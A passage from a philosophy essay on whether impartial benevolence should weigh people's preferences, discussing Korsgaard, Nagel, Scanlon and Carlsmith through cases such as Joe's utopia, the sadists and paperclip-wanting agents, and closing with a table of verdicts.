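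Love also seems a poor model for impartial benevolence, because people love only a few others and favour them. White replies that one can love all the members of a kind, such as all philosophers or all human beings, without having each one in mind. But White thinks most people shouldn't love everyone this way, because that would leave no room for special love of friends and family. They should instead come as close to it as they can, which means at least respecting everyone. White argues that this respect includes not overriding people's choices for their own good and not adding up benefits across different people.

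Refusing to add matters here because so many of the troubles with preference utilitarianism came from adding. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) explains why someone might refuse. Suppose a person's happiness becomes valuable to others because they recognize her as a person and come to share her ends, rather than being valuable in itself, as some people think a sunset is. Then everything good is good for someone. If you and I are both happy, each of us has something good, but the total is good for nobody. In the random-agent model, the best of a million worlds gave 10,000 agents a total gain of 530, although each gained only 0.05. On Korsgaard's view, nobody receives the 530, so the benefactor has no reason to pursue it.

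Korsgaard's picture of morality also differs from the one that gave rise to the dilemma. She complains that philosophers keep imagining one person doing something to or for another, when they should imagine people doing something together. On this picture, Joe's benefactor should talk to him about the utopia instead of asking what to do for him. If he can persuade her that it is worth wanting, it becomes a project they share. If he can't, Korsgaard thinks she still has a reason to help him, because we should promote people's ends out of respect for the people rather than because we see value in the ends.

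But a benefactor who never adds up benefits to different people has trouble deciding whom to help. If she can send medicine to a village of 10 or to a village of 1,000, most people would say the numbers matter. Korsgaard accepts that nobody can act on everyone's reasons, and concludes that we can't have a duty to do so. She suggests that nearness makes some people's reasons apply to you, so that someone in your neighbourhood who needs help right now gives you a reason to act. This is sensible advice for a neighbour, but a donor choosing between distant strangers usually has no one nearby to respond to, and if she does, impartial benevolence is supposed to stop her from favouring that person.

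### Welfare for the goal, consent for the limits

A hedonist who thinks the experience machine would be best for Joe can still refuse to push him in, because he hasn't consented. Her theory of welfare describes what benefits people, and a separate rule limits what she may do to them.

Most people already accept rules of this kind. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel imagines that you have crashed your car on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. You find a house where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She doesn't believe your story and locks herself in the bathroom. She might tell you where her car keys are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door. This would be a minor harm compared with your friends not reaching a hospital, yet most people would hesitate. Nagel thinks this shows that they recognize a special reason against doing such things to people.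 The reason goes beyond the badness of a twisted arm, since we wouldn't give up an equally important benefit to stop somebody else from twisting a child's arm.

He admits that such reasons are puzzling. If the child's interests explain why you shouldn't hurt him, why don't they give everyone an equally strong reason to prevent it? The experience machine is even more puzzling, because Joe is both the person in the child's place and the person the act is meant to help. The objection must therefore be that it is up to Joe what happens to him, not that the hedonist sacrifices him for others. This is also why a dentist may hurt a patient who has agreed to the treatment. The objection would no longer apply if Joe asked to go into the machine.

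The rule also improves the hedonist's response to cruelty. A hedonist who only adds up pleasure must let the woman in the desert suffer if enough spectators slightly enjoy watching it. One who also needs her consent may not torture her for them. If she has broken her leg in a fall, it is less obvious that leaving her there counts as doing something to her. But Nagel says rules of this kind apply to harm we intentionally permit as well as to harm we do. So leaving her there so that the spectators can keep enjoying themselves would break the rule, though leaving her because other people needed help more urgently would not.

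When it comes to presents, however, consent settles very little, because Joe likes the cruise better than nothing and has no good reason to turn it down. Bob is in the same position. If he refuses his 5 units of pleasure under option (a), Sally still gets hers, and his preference score is:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

If he accepts them, he scores 5. He would score 7.2 if the benefactor chose (b), but he can't make her choose it by refusing. Requiring his consent lets him veto her offer, but he needs a say in which offer she makes. The rule blocks every gift that fails the weak form of the golden rule test, and lets the benefactor choose among the rest using her theory of welfare.

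She could strengthen the rule by requiring people to consent to her choice over everything else she could have done with the same resources. Joe would then get his utopia. But she would be stuck whenever people disagreed. Alan, Betty and Chico could never agree on a fruit, and the conservationist could refuse consent for the paperclips as firmly as the woman refuses consent for her suffering. To treat those refusals differently, the benefactor would have to say that the woman's body is hers and the desert isn't the conservationist's. She would then need an account of what belongs to whom, as well as a theory of welfare and a rule about consent.

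### The monument and the mountain

A benefactor could also hold that not everything a person wants gives him a claim on her help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagines someone who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more than food, but it doesn't follow that his claim to help with building it is as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be.

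Scanlon uses the example to distinguish two standards for comparing different people's gains and losses. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and an objective standard relies on something else as well. He thinks that subjective standards conflict badly with our judgments about which needs are urgent, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones. But he says the reasons for doing so seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". One difficulty is that if we say food is more urgent than a monument because it matters more to a good life, the builder can ask whose idea of a good life we mean.

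Nagel's explanation doesn't depend on ranking ways of life. He distinguishes agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone, from agent-relative reasons, which are reasons only for a particular person. If you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger if his pain is much worse, because severe pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. But if you badly want to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart, you have a reason to practise, and other people have little or no reason to care whether you succeed. Nagel gives a similar example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro.

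Roughly, nobody has to adopt any particular values to find a headache bad, whereas a person who wants to climb a mountain has made the climb important, only from his own point of view, by taking it up as a project. Others can understand that point of view without sharing it. Nagel concludes that satisfying preferences has no general value that everyone has reason to promote. The climber's success may still matter a little to other people, because success is pleasant and failure is painful.

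Korsgaard puts part of this in terms of authority. If every desire gave everyone a reason, each of us could legislate for the whole human race just by wanting something. People are clearly the right judges of what their own lives should feel like. But if someone wants her statue to stand on a university campus after she dies, Nagel thinks it would be odd for her wish to give everyone a reason to put it there, as though she were in charge of how the campus should look.

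This excludes the sadists, who have no more authority over a stranger's suffering than the woman has over the campus, as well as the man with the tennis balls and the random agents. Unfortunately, it excludes Joe and Bob too. Nagel says that the values we adopt include "particular concerns for other people", so Bob's devotion to Sally gives reasons to Bob but not to the benefactor, and she should choose (a). Joe's wish for a utopia gives her no reason either. The happiness of the people in a utopia is a reason for anyone to want one, but she would have that reason even if Joe didn't want one. If she is acting only for Joe's sake, she should consider his pleasure, which again means booking the cruise.

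Nagel's distinction between involuntary and adopted desires is also too rough for these cases, and he says himself that he means it only roughly. Bob may never have decided to care about Sally, just as most parents never decide to care about their children. The builder may feel that his god called him to the work.

Thomas E. Hill finds the contrast between pains and projects plausible in the cases Nagel considers, but doubts that it holds in general. In one example, Judy has spent thirty years building up an institution, and a stranger can either cure her headache or save the institution without her knowing, but not both. Nagel's view seems to favour curing the headache, but many people would save the institution.

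Korsgaard argues that Nagel misdescribes what ambitious people want. She imagines that her own ambition is to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will require. She wants teachers to require it only if it is good. She thinks somebody should write a book good enough to be required reading, and she wants to be the one who writes it. Only her wish to be the author is personal. If that wish alone gave her a reason to act, she would have a reason to stop a rival from finishing a better book, and neither she nor anyone else thinks she does.

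Nagel doesn't mention why his climber wants to reach the top, but most climbers can likewise explain the appeal: the views, the struggle with the elements, the satisfaction of overcoming fear. Someone who has never climbed can understand these reasons and might come to share them. So such a wish is less private than Nagel supposes, and Korsgaard thinks it can give other people a reason to help.

Joe would do well by this standard, since he can explain the appeal of a utopia to almost anyone. The man with the tennis balls would have more trouble. Korsgaard says that a person who can only answer "I just want to" isn't offering a reason, though she adds that he may be inarticulate or his listener may be at fault. She also calls the wish for a posthumous statue vanity, and suggests that it may not give even the person who has it a reason to act. Someone has to decide which wishes give no reason,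 and a benefactor who decides for herself may turn down wishes only because they are foreign to her.

### Letting the builder decide

Nagel makes one concession that could help Joe. He thinks everyone has a reason to care about other people's liberty and opportunities, as well as their health and food, because people need these things whatever projects they have. This suggests a division of labour in which the benefactor uses an objective standard to decide how much help each person should get, and the recipient decides what to do with it.

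Under this arrangement, the hungry builder has a claim to enough money for a decent diet, and he may spend it on stone instead. Joe gets the money for the cruise and can give it to the people working on his utopia. Nobody overrules anyone's considered wishes, and stronger or stranger wishes don't entitle anyone to a larger share. A million paperclip maximizers who are already comfortable would have no claim, however much they wanted paperclips.

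The arrangement runs into difficulty a week later, when the builder has spent his money and needs food as urgently as before. If the benefactor pays again, she is funding the monument in instalments with money that other people have a claim to for food. If she refuses, she lets him starve. She could give him meals that he can't sell, but then she is deciding for him after all. She might reasonably say that he has had his share, although this is harder to say to a man who is visibly starving.

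Some benefits can't be given as cash, either. Bob can pass on money but perhaps not pleasure, and the injured pianist needed a surgeon to operate on her hand. The benefactor then still has to choose between giving what she thinks the person needs and giving what the person asks for.

### Apples for people who want them

Carlsmith concludes in his 2021 essay that altruists should accept being a little like Johnny Appleseed. They have some idea of the lives, experiences and opportunities they hope others can have, and they should offer these to people who want them. They shouldn't force apple trees on a farmer who doesn't want them, but they can move on to a farmer who does.

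He softens this position by adding that altruists should lean very strongly towards helping people on their own terms, especially people they already share the world with, so Billy should usually get the Xbox. He also adds that much of what we owe to those who want very different things can come from cooperation rather than altruism. Even agents with nothing else in common often want to live in peace, trade and agree on rules. Someone who wants Clippy's cooperation has a good reason to find out what Clippy would like, even if she doesn't care about paperclips.

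This explains why he would make Clippy a few paperclips but wouldn't give up hospitals for paperclip factories in distant star systems. The distant maximizers don't want what he has to offer and can't trade with him.

Carlsmith grants that Appleseed is less impartial than he may have hoped, since he pays more attention to people who share his tastes. But Carlsmith also says that this depends on how impartiality is defined, because Appleseed is equally happy to give a tree to anyone who wants one. This defence works better for some gifts than for others. Suppose a charity serves free pork to anyone who comes. Observant Jews and Muslims in the town go hungry, and they would be right to say that the charity doesn't treat them equally. They would hardly be reassured to hear that its founder would happily feed them as soon as they wanted pork. A charity that offers pain relief is in a much better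 position, because nearly everyone wants it.

Carlsmith thinks most humans share much of his picture of a good life. If he's right, the partiality will seldom show when one human helps another. It does show with Clippy. Appleseed can offer her a flourishing life that she doesn't much want, which would impose his taste on her, or offer her nothing, which would neglect her.

Cooperation is supposed to fill some of this gap, but it works best for those who have something to offer. Carlsmith worries that treating all of morality as cooperation would give the wrong answers about powerless beings, such as a mouse that can't return a favour. One could extend cooperation to beings who might easily have had power, by asking what everyone would have agreed to before knowing who would be strong. But some beings could never have been powerful, and he doesn't think our concern for them should depend on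 a bargain they could never have made.

Direct concern is enough to lead Appleseed to help most powerless beings. The mouse wants warmth, and Appleseed likes to give warmth. The difficult case is someone both powerless and strange, such as a small, conscious Clippy who has no property, can't build anything, will never be able to help anyone, and wants one more paperclip. Neither Appleseed's own tastes nor his self-interest would lead him to give her one. If he makes her a paperclip anyway, as Carlsmith says he would, he must be giving some weight to her wish just because it is hers.

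### Being nicer than Clippy

Carlsmith returned to this in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay about how humans and AI systems with different values should treat one another. He still rejects pure preference utilitarianism, but he says more firmly than before that other agents' preferences deserve some weight in their own right. If aliens don't want to be killed, that is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their other values. He calls this being nice, which includes treating others with respect and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. It doesn't require adopting their values, particularly if those values are evil rather than merely pointless.

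Carlsmith also gives a large role to boundaries. He imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly, and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Liberal societies don't usually let people interfere with a neighbour's hobby, even if they think it wasteful. Carlsmith calls a preference about what someone else does with what is properly theirs a meddling preference. He thinks a nice person often has such preferences and doesn't act on them. If she woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip makers who neither suffered nor enjoyed much, it would probably be right for her to leave their factories alone.

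Boundaries help with the sadists because the woman's body is hers, and they want her to suffer without her agreement. This holds however many sadists there are and whether or not they bear her any malice, so boundaries also protect her from the beings who merely find her brain activity beautiful. Boundaries limit what one may do rather than which wishes one may consider, so Joe's and Bob's wishes can still count, although both are about other people.

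But respecting boundaries doesn't settle which present Granny should buy. Boundaries prevent her from dictating how Billy spends his afternoons in his bedroom, but they also leave her free to spend her own money as she likes, so she can buy the guide without crossing one. Only the weight she gives to his preferences can lead her to buy the Xbox, and Carlsmith doesn't say how large that weight should be.

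Giving strangers' wishes a small weight isn't enough to avoid the second horn if the weighted wishes add up without limit. Suppose the benefactor's own wish for hospitals has a strength of 1,000, each maximizer's wish for factories has a strength of 1, and she counts a stranger's wish at a hundredth of its strength. Then 100,000 maximizers are enough for a tie, and with one more, she should build the factories.

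She could instead reserve a fixed share of her resources, say 10%, for other agents' wishes. The hospitals would be safe, and she would treat all the agents alike. But each agent's share would shrink as their number grew, from 0.1% of her resources with 100 agents to 0.0001% with 100,000, while her own values would keep their 90% however many people disagreed with her. This may be generous, but it is not what people usually mean by giving everyone's good equal weight.

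Carlsmith describes niceness as responsiveness to the agents one is interacting with, which suggests another limit on whose wishes count. The distant maximizers will never interact with anyone on Earth, so perhaps their wishes needn't count. But a strict limit would also exclude the wishes of people in the far future and of strangers whom a donor affects without ever dealing with them. The donor would then have to rely on her own idea of what is good for them.

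The later essay is more inclusive toward agents that aren't conscious. Carlsmith lost sympathy for the unconscious paperclip factory in 2021, but in 2024 he says he is unusually open to tolerating and respecting such agents. He doubts that so much in ethics should depend on our present concept of consciousness. He also thinks we would not want aliens to deny us consideration because our minds lack some feature they prize. However, he limits this openness to the parts of ethics concerned with getting along, so he could still decline to spend his own time working for the factory.

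Finally, Carlsmith argues that niceness isn't enough. Suppose the paperclip sect grows rich honestly and legally until it controls most of the resources within humanity's reach, and turns nearly all of them into paperclips, while everyone else keeps an ample garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. In a worse case, everyone's boundaries are respected but love, joy and even consciousness have disappeared. Preventing this requires people who want such things to exist and have enough power to bring them about, so an altruist who respects others' boundaries still has to promote what he values.

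### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each position implies about five of the earlier cases. The benefactor in the second row is a hedonist, and the third row follows Nagel.

| Position | Joe: cruise or utopia | Sally and Bob | Tennis balls | Random agents | Sadists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with permissible ends | Utopia | (b) | May add one | May help some | Refuse |
| Welfare, limited by consent | Cruise, if he accepts | (a), if they accept | Leave the box alone | Ignore | Refuse |
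| Only some wishes have a claim | Cruise, or its price in cash | (a) | Leave the box alone | Ignore | Refuse |
| Apples for those who want them, plus niceness | Utopia | (b) | Add one if it is cheap | Small favours at most | Refuse |

Under all four positions, the benefactor refuses the sadists and doesn't have to randomize the universe. Each position allows this because it relies on something besides the strength of people's preferences: a moral test, a theory of welfare, a limit on people's authority, or the benefactor's own values together with respect for boundaries.

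The positions differ on Joe, Bob and the man with the tennis balls, whose wishes are harmless. The second and third positions measure what people have a claim to, so they can say in principle how much Joe should get compared with anyone else, but their measures leave out what he cares about most. Under the first and last positions, the benefactor gives Joe what he asks for. This is workable because neither position commits her to doing the same for everyone who wants something equally strongly. If they did, the random agents would soon be sending her requests, and she would have to treat each one as seriously as Joe's. So these two positions largely leave her to decide how much of her money goes to Joe and how much to the next person who asks.
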